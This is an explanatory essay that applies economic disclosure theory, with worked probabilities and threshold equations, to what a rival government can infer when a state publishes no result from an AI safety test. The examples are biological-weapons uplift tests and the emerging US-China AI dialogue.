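# Silence on AI safety findings when rivals do not know what a state has tested

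## What is a state silent about, and why would a rival read anything into it?

Governments and AI companies test whether new AI models can do dangerous things, and they publish some of the results. Suppose state A has a new model, and its rival, state B, reads everything A publishes about it. B finds no report on whether the model can help somebody build a biological weapon.

B can explain a missing result in three ways. A may never have run the test. A may have run it, got a reassuring result and withheld it, either because the test materials would help a weapon-maker or because some office never cleared the document. Or A may have run it, got an alarming result and withheld that. In each case B sees only silence, meaning the absence of any published result for a given test, whatever the reason.

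B's main problem is telling whether A never ran the test or is withholding a bad result, because the two call for different responses. If A never ran the test, nobody in A knows the answer either, and B might make progress by offering a method for finding out. If A is withholding a bad result, its officials know of a danger and have decided not to tell B. B might then stock up on vaccines and press for answers through its diplomats, and it would have reason to doubt what A publishes about other models. Withholding a clean result does B little direct harm, but each time A does so, silence becomes a little more normal and harder to interpret.

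A rival looks for A's report because the danger would not stay inside A's borders. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, names biological misuse and AI-enabled cyber risks as logical starting points for cooperation between China and the United States. In a second text, it warns that small groups, or even individuals, could gain biological abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. A group that got help from A's model could release a pathogen anywhere, including in B.

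### Tests, findings and reports

A safety test is an experiment on an AI model meant to show whether it has a dangerous ability or behaves unsafely. For biological weapons, testers can ask the model expert questions about growing and handling pathogens, or have specialists spend days trying to get a usable plan out of it. The most expensive design gives one group of novices the model and another group only an internet connection, then compares how far each gets with a harmless laboratory task that calls for similar skills. A finding is the result of a test that somebody has run. A model fails a test by showing the ability or behaviour the testers were worried about, so a high score on a test of dangerous ability is a failure.

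Some states have institutes that test AI models, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and these have published reports on some models. Companies do much of the testing before they release a model, and a government then relies on what the company tells it. These arrangements are still changing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies that signed the Trump administration's accord on AI safety agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The milestones CNA lists concern checks inside each company, and none covers publishing the results.

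So the state in the example partly stands in for several organisations. A's test inventory is the full list of safety tests it has run, disclosed or not, and it makes sense to include tests by companies that report to A's government. A test that a company never mentioned to any official is an awkward case, because it looks to B like concealment by A, even though A's officials would honestly say that they know of no such test.

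A useful report names the model and its version, since further training can change what a model can do. It describes the ability tested and the method, including how long the testers tried, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were switched on. It then gives the result, often compared with a threshold or an older model's score.

The theory assumes that B can verify such a report, so that A can withhold a result but cannot fake one. This is a strong assumption for states. B could rerun a test if A's companies sell access to the model or release it for download, but not if A keeps the model inside a ministry or keeps the test questions secret because they are hazardous. Even with access, B might be testing a public version with safeguards when A's testers used one without them. An inspector whom both sides trust could check A's reports, but without some check of this kind B has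 to doubt the reports as well as the silences.

Verification also covers only what A has published. Even if B confirms that five reassuring reports are accurate, A may have run a sixth test and kept the result secret. To rule that out, B would need a complete list of A's tests, which is the information a rival is least likely to see.

### Updating by odds

Suppose that before B learns anything about A's publications, it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model would fail the biological-weapons test, whether or not anybody has run it. The odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing compared with the chance of passing, are then 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

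When B sees new evidence, it multiplies its odds that the model fails by how many times as likely that evidence is if the model fails than if it passes. If silence is four times as likely when the model fails, odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4, or a 50% chance. Statisticians call this multiplier a Bayes factor. When the evidence is silence, we can call it the weight of silence.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 20 of 100 models like this one would fail the test, and A stays silent about 80% of the failing models and 20% of the passing ones. A is then silent about 16 models that would fail and 16 that would pass, so half of the models it is silent about would fail.

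The weight of silence depends on what B believes about A's habits. If B believes A publishes nothing about any model, B expects silence equally after a pass or a failure, so the weight is 1 and B's estimate stays at 20%. The same holds if B believes A never runs biological tests.

The weight can fall below 1, which makes silence evidence that a model is safe. A state that is quick to warn others about failures but seldom publishes clean results would be silent mostly about safe models. If it stayed silent about 20% of failing models and 80% of passing ones, the weight would be one quarter. B's odds that the model failed would then move from 1:4 to 1:16, lowering the probability of failure from 20% to about 6%.

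B's conclusion also depends on its starting estimate. If B had started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, a weight of four would have raised the odds to 4 to 19, about 17%. B would then have good reason both to find the silence suspicious and to think the model is probably safe. People who argue about a rival's secrecy often treat these two judgements as one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to tell each other

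The obvious real-world example of A and B is the United States and China, which began building channels for talking about AI risk in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that officials from the two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024, and that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima later that year that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

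During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. They agreed on its form at a summit in Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

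Testing first came up in public statements on 10 November, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He also described the incident channel as a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. Both remarks appear in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

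Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI to prevent safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI alone, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

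Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

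These statements mix several kinds of communication, and only one kind would tell B what it wants to know about A's model. An incident alert is a message that something has already gone wrong. Alerts are the most settled part, since both governments have agreed to set up a channel, though the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what notice each side would give the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on. Washington has started on the domestic system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October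 that Trump's AI task force was telling companies to report incidents.

Silence on an alert channel is supposed to be good news, as with the state that only publishes warnings, and B can sometimes check whether it is. The likely trigger Triolo describes for an alert is an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Such an agent may leave traces that B's own engineers can find. A test result, however, leaves no trace outside the organisation that ran the test.

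In an exchange of testing methods, A and B would tell each other how they test models. Bessent said he expected such an exchange, but KJZZ and AsiaOne mention none in their accounts of the days after Shenzhen. If it happens, B will learn which tests A knows how to run, but not whether A ran a particular test on a particular model.

None of the official statements quoted in the press commits either state to tell the other what its safety testers found, or to publish it, so anything either state publishes about its tests is voluntary. Outside proposals do not go that far either. Before the talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The politics make more ambitious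 terms unlikely for now. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### A theory made for companies

A branch of economics that grew up around corporate disclosure studies this kind of choice. A manager knows something that investors do not, such as how well a new product works. The law punishes lies but often lets the manager stay silent, and investors take that silence into account when they decide what to pay for the shares. Under certain conditions, every manager with anything better than the worst news discloses it, so investors infer the worst from silence. Economists call this reasoning unraveling. Later work dropped one of those conditions and studied what happens when investors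 are unsure whether the manager has any information to disclose, just as B is unsure whether A does.

Economists proved these results for firms and their investors. No established literature extends them to states that test AI models, so any argument that uses A and B applies the results to states by analogy, and its numbers are illustrative.

The analogy is weakest on motive. A manager nearly always wants a higher share price, so investors can assume that the firm would have announced good news. A's motives are harder to guess, because it may want to reassure B, or it may prefer that B overestimate A's models and so withhold a clean result on purpose. A firm's share price can also fall within minutes of a missed announcement, whereas B's reaction may be slow and partly secret, with little noticeable effect on A. Firms also have auditors who can inspect their accounts and courts that can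 punish false statements, but the agreements between Washington and Beijing provide for neither.

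## When does silence amount to a confession?

Silence amounts to a confession when a rival state can rule out every innocent reason for it. Economists worked out the conditions by studying sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers by saying nothing about a product's quality. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to show a buyer. In both papers, buyers take any omission as bad news, so the seller ends up disclosing everything, a result known as unraveling.

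### From grade 5 down to grade 1

Suppose A has run a safety test that grades a model from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and 1 is a failure. B knows that A ran the test but doesn't know the grade. B initially thinks all five grades are equally likely, so its average estimate is 3 and it sees a 20% chance of failure. A wants B to think the model is as safe as possible, and can either publish the true grade or publish nothing.

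If A stayed silent whatever its grade, B would learn nothing from the silence and would keep its estimate at 3. But a state with a 5 does better by publishing it, and B can work that out. B therefore takes silence to mean a grade of 4 or less, which averages 2.5.

Now a state with a 4 has a reason to publish, because B will otherwise assume its model is a 2.5, the average. Once B expects a state with a 4 to publish, it takes silence to mean a 3 or less, with an average of 2, so a state with a 3 publishes too. Silence then means a 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a state with a 2 also publishes. That leaves only a state with a 1, which gains nothing by staying silent because B already takes silence to mean a 1.

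At the end of the chain, A is never silent about a model that passed. The weight of silence is then infinite, so B's estimate of the chance that the model failed rises from 20% to 100%, as it would from any starting estimate above zero.

Nobody has to go through these steps in real time. Grossman gives a shorter proof. If states with two different grades both stayed silent, B would have to give them the same estimate, somewhere between the two grades, and the state with the better grade could do better by publishing. So states with different grades can't both stay silent. The argument also works on a continuous scale. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows this with students whose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose, the silent ones average 2.9, so everybody above 2.9 wants to disclose. The average of the silent then drops to 2.45,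 and it keeps falling towards 2.0 as more students disclose.

Grossman's example is a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't put a false number on the label but can leave the label off, and a rational buyer who sees no label assumes the box is empty. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes a label that reads "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written seven. If A announced only that its model had scored "at least 3", B should likewise conclude that the score was exactly 3.

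The argument holds without competition or a track record. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that competing sellers would disclose, and found it remarkable that a monopolist would too. A is a monopolist, since nobody else holds its findings. Buyers also need no past dealings with the seller, because they reason from the seller's motives, so B could draw the inference from the first silence it saw.

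Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, governments don't need laws forcing sellers to disclose. For states, this would mean it hardly matters whether Washington and Beijing promise to publish their findings, because each would infer the other's findings from its silence. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about applying the conclusion where disclosure is costly, and cost is only one reason the inference could fail between states.

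### What the chain takes for granted

Between two states, the chain needs all of the following:

- B knows that A ran the test.
- A can withhold a result but can't fake one.
- Reporting costs A nothing.
- B knows which results A would like it to believe.
- B reasons through the chain to the end, and A expects it to.

Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter add in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* that both sides must interpret the information the same way. The last condition, that B knows A ran the test, needs the most attention.

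### Results that B can't check or reads differently

If A could fake results without being caught, it would publish a 5 even if its real result was a 1. B would then ignore every 5, and its estimate would stay at 3 whether A reported or not. Rival governments are close to this position whenever one can't get access to the other's model or test questions.

Grossman's sellers back their claims with warranties, and buyers treat a claim without one as if the seller had said nothing. By the same logic, if A could let B check a report but refuses, B should treat the report as silence. This is fair only if A could let B check the result without handing over hazardous material or military secrets, which will often be impossible for a biological-weapons test.

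The claim also has to be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world with one who states his medical school and class rank. Announcing that a model is safe resembles the first doctor's claim, while reporting a named version's score on a named test is more like the second's.

Silence is also harder to interpret if the two countries grade results differently. A's testers might give a model a 4 where B's would give the same performance a 2. A would then publish some results that alarm B and withhold others that B would have found reassuring, and B could no longer infer from A's silence how the model would score on B's own scale. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected could help, even if neither country shared any findings, by bringing the two scales closer together.

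### Results that cost too much to report

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed disclosure that carries a fixed cost, such as giving useful information to competitors. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises his result that managers disclose only news good enough to be worth the cost, so a higher cost raises the threshold for disclosure. Suppose reporting harms A as much as losing 1.2 grades in B's estimate. A state with a 5 still reports. So does a state with a 4, because reporting leaves it with 2.8 and silence would give it 2.5. A state with a 3 stays silent, because reporting would leave it with 1.8 and silence gives it 2. Silence now means a 1, a 2 or a 3, and the chance of failure is one in three.

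In Verrecchia's model, everybody knows that the manager has the information, so silence can mean that it is too costly to report, but not that there is nothing to report. Smith recommends this kind of model for cases where the information plainly exists, such as when firms black out parts of a contract they must file with the regulator. For clinical trials, whose results arrive at times investors can't predict, Smith suggests a model in which investors are unsure whether there is any result yet. A safety test that A has announced, but whose result it has classified, resembles the blacked-out contract.

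### What A wants B to believe

Unlike a seller, A may want to look dangerous. If B knows whether A does, B can still infer a great deal from A's silence. If A wants B to be afraid, the order of reporting reverses. A state with a 1 reports first, then a state with a 2, and so on until silence means a 5.

Silence is harder to interpret when B doesn't know whether A wants to reassure it or frighten it. Neither Grossman nor Milgrom covers this case, but the five grades can be used to work it out. Suppose B thinks the two motives are equally likely. A state that wants to reassure publishes a 4 or a 5 and hides a 1 or a 2, while a state that wants to frighten does the opposite. A state with a 3 gains nothing either way, so assume it reports. Silence then leaves B with a 1, a 2, a 4 or a 5, all equally likely. Its average estimate is still 3, and the chance of failure has risen only from 20% to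 25%. B knows that A has a finding and that it isn't a 3, but has learned almost nothing about whether the model is safe.

Even when the reader knows A's motive, silence may not amount to a confession if A has nothing to gain from being fully understood. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies settings of this kind. For example, a buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a product will be charged that much, so she gains nothing by proving it. The paper shows that, under some further conditions, almost any outcome is possible, from full disclosure to none at all, so silence has no single correct reading. More precisely, the sender and the reader can come as close as they like to any pair of payoffs they could have reached if the sender had committed in advance to a rule for releasing information.

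One of their applications is bargaining over policy, which is closer to what rival states do. One side proposes a policy, and the other accepts it or keeps the status quo. Suppose B proposes limits on advanced models and always wants stricter ones, while A decides whether to accept. On a scale where 0 means no limits, suppose also that A would want limits of 1 after a reassuring finding and 2 after an alarming one. A accepts any limit that is no further from its preferred level than 0 is, so it would accept up to 2 after a reassuring finding and up to 4 after an alarming one.

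If A reports the alarming finding, B proposes 4, and A ends up no better off than with no agreement. If A stays silent and B thinks both findings equally likely, a cautious B proposes 2, which A would accept with either finding. A then gets exactly the limits it wanted. A state with the reassuring finding also gains nothing by reporting, since B would propose 2 anyway. A therefore stays silent whichever finding it has, and the weight of silence is 1, even though B knows that A ran the test and B could check any result A showed it.

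So how well the original argument fits two governments depends on how B would respond to A's test results. If B would relax after a good result, A has the seller's motive to publish one. If B would use any result to drive a harder bargain, A has a reason to stay quiet that has little to do with how dangerous its model is.

### Reasoning to the end

Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude at the end of the chain as "extreme skepticism". If B is less sceptical and ignores silence, keeping its estimate at 3, states with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent and B will overrate them, since the silent models average 1.5. The chain also breaks if A wrongly expects B to ignore silence. A will then withhold a 2 that it should have published, and B will take it for a 1.

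Governments are probably better than shoppers at interpreting silence, because they employ analysts to think about what a rival is hiding. But Ali and colleagues list naive readers among the known obstacles to unraveling, and analysts still have to persuade the people who make decisions.

Milgrom points out that a buyer could also decide to ignore everything the salesman says. The salesman then has no reason to say anything informative, and each is responding sensibly to the other. Milgrom rules this out because it seems unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise and relevant information. Such behavior is easier to imagine between rival governments. If B's officials dismiss every report from A as propaganda, A loses nothing by staying silent, so B can infer nothing from its silence.

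### Knowing that there was a test

The remaining assumption is that B knows A ran the test. Grossman reasonably assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. The assumption is also reasonable for a company's earnings, and Smith asks how a firm could fail to have some worthwhile information about those. But a safety finding exists only if somebody decided to pay for the experiment and found people to run it. A trial with novices takes laboratory space and volunteers, so a government could be silent because it never ran one.

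Milgrom acknowledged that his model relies heavily on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so to tell when the seller is concealing something. He suggested a version in which the number of facts the seller holds is random and cannot be verified, but he did not explore it.

Asking A for its result may not tell B whether A has one. Grossman says in a footnote that a buyer who knows which few facts matter can ask the seller for them, and will take a refusal as bad news. But instead of refusing, A can answer that it never ran the test. A can prove that it has a result by publishing it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has none. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter assume the same in their model, where a manager without information can't credibly say so. A state that was hiding a 1 and was willing to lie would therefore give B the same answer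 as a state that never ran the test. The rule against faking doesn't prevent this, because it covers only results that A publishes.

The chain then breaks at the first step. A state with a 5 still publishes it, but silence now means either 4 or less or no test, and an untested model could be a 5. Untested models raise B's estimate of the silent group, and a state with a 1 can hide among them. In *Module 4*, Duke University lecture slides, Jiang calls this the "benefit of doubt" that investors give a silent manager.

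To get that benefit, A only has to keep secret which tests it has run. Its published reports can all be accurate, cheap to produce and open to checking, and B can reason perfectly and know A's motives. How much B can then infer from A's silence depends on how likely B thinks it is that A ran the test, a problem the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied in 1985.

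## How much does doubt about one test weaken the inference?

Suppose a test has only two results, pass and fail, and A publishes every pass and hides every failure. B doesn't know whether A ran the test and puts the probability that it did at q.

If the model would fail, B always sees silence, because A either hid the failure or never ran the test. If the model would pass, B sees silence only when A never ran the test, which has probability 1 − q. The weight of silence is therefore 1/(1 − q). It equals 1 when B is sure that A never ran the test and rises toward infinity as B becomes certain that A did.

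Suppose that 20 of 100 models would fail a test and that q, the chance that A has tested a given model, is 0.75. A tests 15 of the failing models and 60 of the passing ones, and publishes the 60 passes. Of the 40 models with no report, 20 would fail, so B's estimate of the chance that such a model would fail rises from 20% to 50%. But A is hiding a failure in only 15 of the 40 cases. It never tested the other 25 models, and its officials know no more than B does about whether they would fail.

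The table repeats the count for four values of q, with B starting each time from a 20% chance of failure.

| q | Weight of silence | Chance that the model would fail, after silence | Chance that A is hiding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 71% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 96% | 95% |

A small doubt about whether A ran the test greatly weakens B's inference. A 10% chance that A never ran it lowers B's estimate from 100% to 71%. Extra knowledge matters much less when B starts out knowing little. Going from having no idea that A tests at all to thinking there is an even chance that it ran the test only doubles the odds.

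The probability that the model is dangerous and the probability that A is hiding a failure, shown in the last two columns, are far apart when q is low. At q = 0.5, B should consider danger twice as likely as concealment. B therefore needs a higher q to justify accusing A of concealment than to justify taking precautions.

The same calculation can be worked backwards to check a claim. Suppose an official in B argues that A's silence raises the probability of failure from an agreed 20% to 90%. That moves the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, which takes a weight of 36, so the official must be at least 97% sure that A ran the test. If the starting estimate had been 5%, the official would have to be more than 99% sure.

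### Tests that A chooses to run or avoid

The table is based on the assumption that A's decision to test is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. That assumption may be wrong in either direction. A might test only the models that worry it, or it might avoid a test that it expects the model to fail.

The weight depends only on how likely A is to test a model that would pass. A stays silent about a model that would fail whether or not it has run the test, so how often A tests such models doesn't affect B's estimate. If A tests 90% of dangerous models but only 50% of safe ones, the weight is 2 rather than 10. If A tests 90% of safe models but only 50% of dangerous ones, because it would rather not know, the weight is still 10 and B's estimate still rises to 71%.

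So a state does not look better to B by avoiding the tests it fears. It does benefit at home, because its officials can more often truthfully say that they have no bad finding. With those last figures, A would be hiding a failure in 36% of the cases where it stays silent, compared with 64% if it had tested 90% of all models.

### When A keeps clean results secret too

Governments also withhold reassuring results. Let d be the probability that A publishes a pass when it has one. B sees a report on a passing model only if A ran the test and published the result, which has probability qd, so the weight of silence becomes 1/(1 − qd).

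Since only the product of q and d matters, A's secrecy about clean results weakens B's inference in the same way as B's doubt about whether A ran the test. If B is 90% sure that A ran the test but thinks A publishes only half its passes, the weight is 1.8 and B's estimate rises from 20% to 31%. The weight and the estimate are the same if B is only 50% sure that A ran the test but thinks A publishes 90% of its passes. Smith, in teaching the model that Dye introduced, similarly notes that the manager who has no information could equally be one who has it but can't credibly convey it, or one who doesn't care about the share price.

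The two situations differ in what A knows. If A tests often and publishes half its passes, it is withholding a finding in 84% of the cases where it is silent, though that finding is usually a pass. If A tests half the time and nearly always publishes a pass, it is withholding a finding in only 22% of them. B should be equally worried about the model in both situations, but it has much more reason to press A for an answer in the first.

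So B also can't fix the problem just by finding out that A ran the test. With q at 1 and d at one half, the weight is only 2. If A classifies everything, even a complete and accurate list of its tests would leave B's estimate unchanged.

A may also publish some of its failures. If it publishes them with probability r, the weight is (1 − qr)/(1 − qd), which is below 1 when A is more likely to publish failures than passes. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, worked out when a sender would behave this way. A manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests are roughly in line with the investors' does the reverse.

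A state might fear a danger more than it wants to look safe if the danger is biological weapons, because a pandemic that starts in B would reach A. Suppose A would publish every outright failure and three quarters of its passes, withholding the mediocre ones. If B thinks there is a 75% chance that A has run the test (q = 0.75), silence would lower B's estimate of the danger from 20% to 12.5%. B therefore has to decide which of A's motives is stronger before drawing any conclusion from silence. Hummel and colleagues also found that, in their model, full disclosure is never a stable outcome once the reader doubts whether the sender knows anything, regardless of their interests.

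### Which results would A hide?

The analysis so far assumes that B knows A's publishing habits. Most safety tests produce a score rather than a pass or fail, so A has to decide which scores are good enough to publish. That choice depends on what B would think if A said nothing, which depends on which scores B expects A to hide.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, solved this problem for companies. He asked why managers hold back information, such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One of his explanations was that investors can't tell a manager who is withholding information from one who has none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found an equation for the point at which managers stop disclosing.

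Suppose A's test gives a result between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest, and B thinks every result is equally likely. B rates each model at the result it expects, so it rates a model with a published result of 0.7 at 0.7, and would rate a model 0.5 if it knew the model was untested. A wants the highest rating it can get. As before, A can withhold a result but not fake one, and reporting has no drawback beyond its effect on the rating. Let q be 0.75, so 75 of every 100 states in A's position have a result and 25 don't.

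If nobody reported, B would rate every state at 0.5, so states with results above 0.5 would do better by publishing. That leaves a silent group of 25 untested states averaging 0.5 and about 37 tested states averaging 0.25, with an overall average of 0.35. States with results above 0.35 then publish too, which lowers the silent group's average to 0.334, and the process practically stops there.

If every state had tested, the silent group's average would have kept falling to 0. Here the 25 untested states keep it from falling below one third. At that point, the silent group has 25 untested states averaging 1/2 and 25 tested states with results between 0 and 1/3, averaging 1/6. Together they average 1/3, which is what a state at the cutoff would get by publishing, so no state would gain by changing its decision. One third is the disclosure threshold, above which a tested state reports its result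 and below which it stays silent.

### The threshold equation

The same reasoning gives the threshold t in the general case. A state with a result of exactly t must be indifferent between reporting and silence, so B's rating of silence must also be t. For the silent group to average t, untested models must exceed t by as much in total as the hidden results fall short of it.

The untested states make up a share 1 − q of all states and average the mean result, so their total excess is (1 − q)(mean − t). For the shortfall, let F(x) be the probability that a result is x or lower. A result of y falls short of t by t − y. Cut that distance into thin slices, and each slice at height x counts once for every result below x, which has probability F(x). Adding up the slices gives the average shortfall, ∫F(x)dx from the lowest possible result to t. Multiplying by q, the share of states that have a result,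 gives Jung and Kwon's equation:

q ∫F(x)dx = (1 − q)(mean − t)

As t rises from the lowest result to the mean, the left side grows from zero and the right side shrinks to zero. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, which is always below the mean, so A never hides an above-average result. Jiang describes investors in this position as sceptical about silence, "but not extremely skeptical".

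When every result from 0 to 1 is equally likely, F(x) is x, the integral is t²/2 and the mean is 1/2. The equation becomes qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and its solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

A then stays silent with probability √(1 − q), and the share of its silences that hide a result is 1 − √(1 − q). For comparison with the pass/fail test, the last column below counts any result under 0.2 as a failure, so B again starts with a 20% probability of failure.

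| q | Threshold, and B's rating of silence | Share of silences that hide a result | Chance that the model would fail, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 92% |

Silence is slightly weaker evidence of failure than it was with two results, when the same four values of q gave 33%, 50%, 71% and 96%. In the first three rows this is because A now also hides weak passes, such as a 0.22. At q = 0.99 the threshold is so low that A publishes its milder failures, which makes a model A stays silent about slightly less likely to have failed.

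The share of silences that hide a result rises with q, but by less than it would if A did not adjust. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) separates two effects. At a fixed threshold, a silent sender who is more likely to be informed is more likely to be concealing something. But a higher q also makes B more suspicious of silence, so A lowers its threshold and publishes more. If q rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and A kept its threshold at 0.41, 79% of silences would hide a result. With the lower threshold, the figure is 68%.

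This adjustment can mislead somebody who looks only at what A publishes. The average published result is 0.71 at q = 0.5 and 0.62 at q = 0.9. If B became more confident over the years that A tests its models, A's published results would get worse even though the models stayed the same. Jiang makes a related prediction that companies become more likely to disclose bad news as an earnings announcement approaches and investors grow surer that the manager knows the figures.

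### A floor for B's suspicion

B may not know which threshold A uses, but it can still work out the lowest rating that A's silence could deserve. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) point out in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* that Dye's threshold produces this rating. At q = 0.75, a state that hid everything below 0.2 would deserve a rating of 0.35 when silent, because its silent group contains few bad results. A state that hid everything below 0.5 would also deserve 0.35, because its silent group contains some fairly good results. Only a cutoff of one third lowers the rating to one third.

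So if B's analysts agree that q is 0.75 and that an untested model should be rated 0.5, they cannot justify rating a model that A is silent about below one third, whatever they think of A's honesty. To justify a lower rating, they would have to argue for a higher q.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also observe that q can be calculated from the rating t that an analyst gives to silence. In the example with equally likely results, q equals 1 − (t/(1 − t))². An analyst who gives a rating of 0.25 to a model whose results A hasn't disclosed is implicitly 89% sure that A ran the test. Dye assumed that investors know q, but B has to estimate it. Two agencies in B that disagree about A's model may therefore be disagreeing about how much A tests.

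Only one threshold can be stable, and Smith and a recent paper on disclosure costs both give the same reason. If B interprets everything correctly, its ratings must average out to the true mean across all states, because over- and underestimates cancel. Suppose two thresholds were both stable, and silence received a higher rating under one of them. Under that threshold, no state would be worse off and the silent ones would be better off, so the average rating would be higher too. This is impossible, because both averages must equal the same mean. So given q and the spread of possible results, A and B don't also need a shared convention about how to read silence.

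### Who pays for the doubt

At q = 0.75, B rates an untested model at 1/3, although untested models are worth 1/2 on average. Of every 100 states, 25 have not tested, and each loses 1/6. Another 25 have tested and conceal their results. Their models are worth 1/6 on average but are also rated at 1/3, so these states gain an average of 1/6 each. The total loss and the total gain are equal, at a little over 4 points per 100 states. States with results above 1/3 publish them and are rated accurately.

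The balance does not depend on the particular numbers, because it restates the threshold equation, which sets the concealers' gain equal to the loss of the untested. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski interpret the equation in nearly the same way, as an expected downgrade for managers without information that balances an expected upgrade for those with it.

An honest state that hasn't run the test is worse off the surer B is that it has. Its rating when silent falls to 0.41 at q = 0.5, to 0.24 at q = 0.9 and to 0.09 at q = 0.99. It can't prove that it has no result, so the more common testing is, the more an untested state loses. The total transfer, however, is largest when q is about 0.62, because beyond that point there are fewer untested states to lose.

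B's errors cancel out on average, but it is wrong about nearly every silent state. It is too suspicious of those that never tested and not suspicious enough of those hiding bad results. If B acted on its ratings, it would put the same diplomatic pressure on a government that has no result as on one that is hiding a bad one.

The untested state can still run the test. At q = 0.75, it could do so secretly, publish a result above one third and hide anything lower. This would raise its average rating from 0.33 to 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 its model deserves before anyone knows the result. If testing takes few resources, B's suspicion gives A a good reason to test and to keep the test secret. A test that needs volunteers and months of laboratory time may still not be worth running.

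### When B learns something bad from elsewhere

Suppose B's engineers get the public version of A's model and show that it often helps with dangerous tasks. They conclude that A's test, if A ran it, can't have given a result above 0.6. Every result from 0 to 0.6 remains equally likely, and q is still 0.75.

The whole problem scales down by the same factor, so the threshold falls from one third to 0.2. A state with a result of 0.25 stayed silent before the news, because silence gave it one third. Now it publishes, because silence gives it only 0.2.

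Jung and Kwon concluded that if investors learn bad news independently and the manager then produces information showing that things aren't as bad as they feared, investors can infer that the manager had been withholding it. For A and B, the inference also requires ruling out that A ran the test in response to the news. If A published a report within days of the news about an experiment that takes months, there would be little doubt that A had started the experiment beforehand.

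B could use this deliberately by publishing its own evidence about A's model, which might draw out a finding that A had kept back. It would draw out only results that are better than B now fears, so a state with a 0.1 would still say nothing. Half of all remaining silences would still hide a result, because that share depends only on q. Smith proves a similar result for bell-shaped distributions, where neither the mean nor the spread of possible values changes how often the manager discloses. A state therefore won't necessarily go silent more often just because its models have become more dangerous or less predictable.

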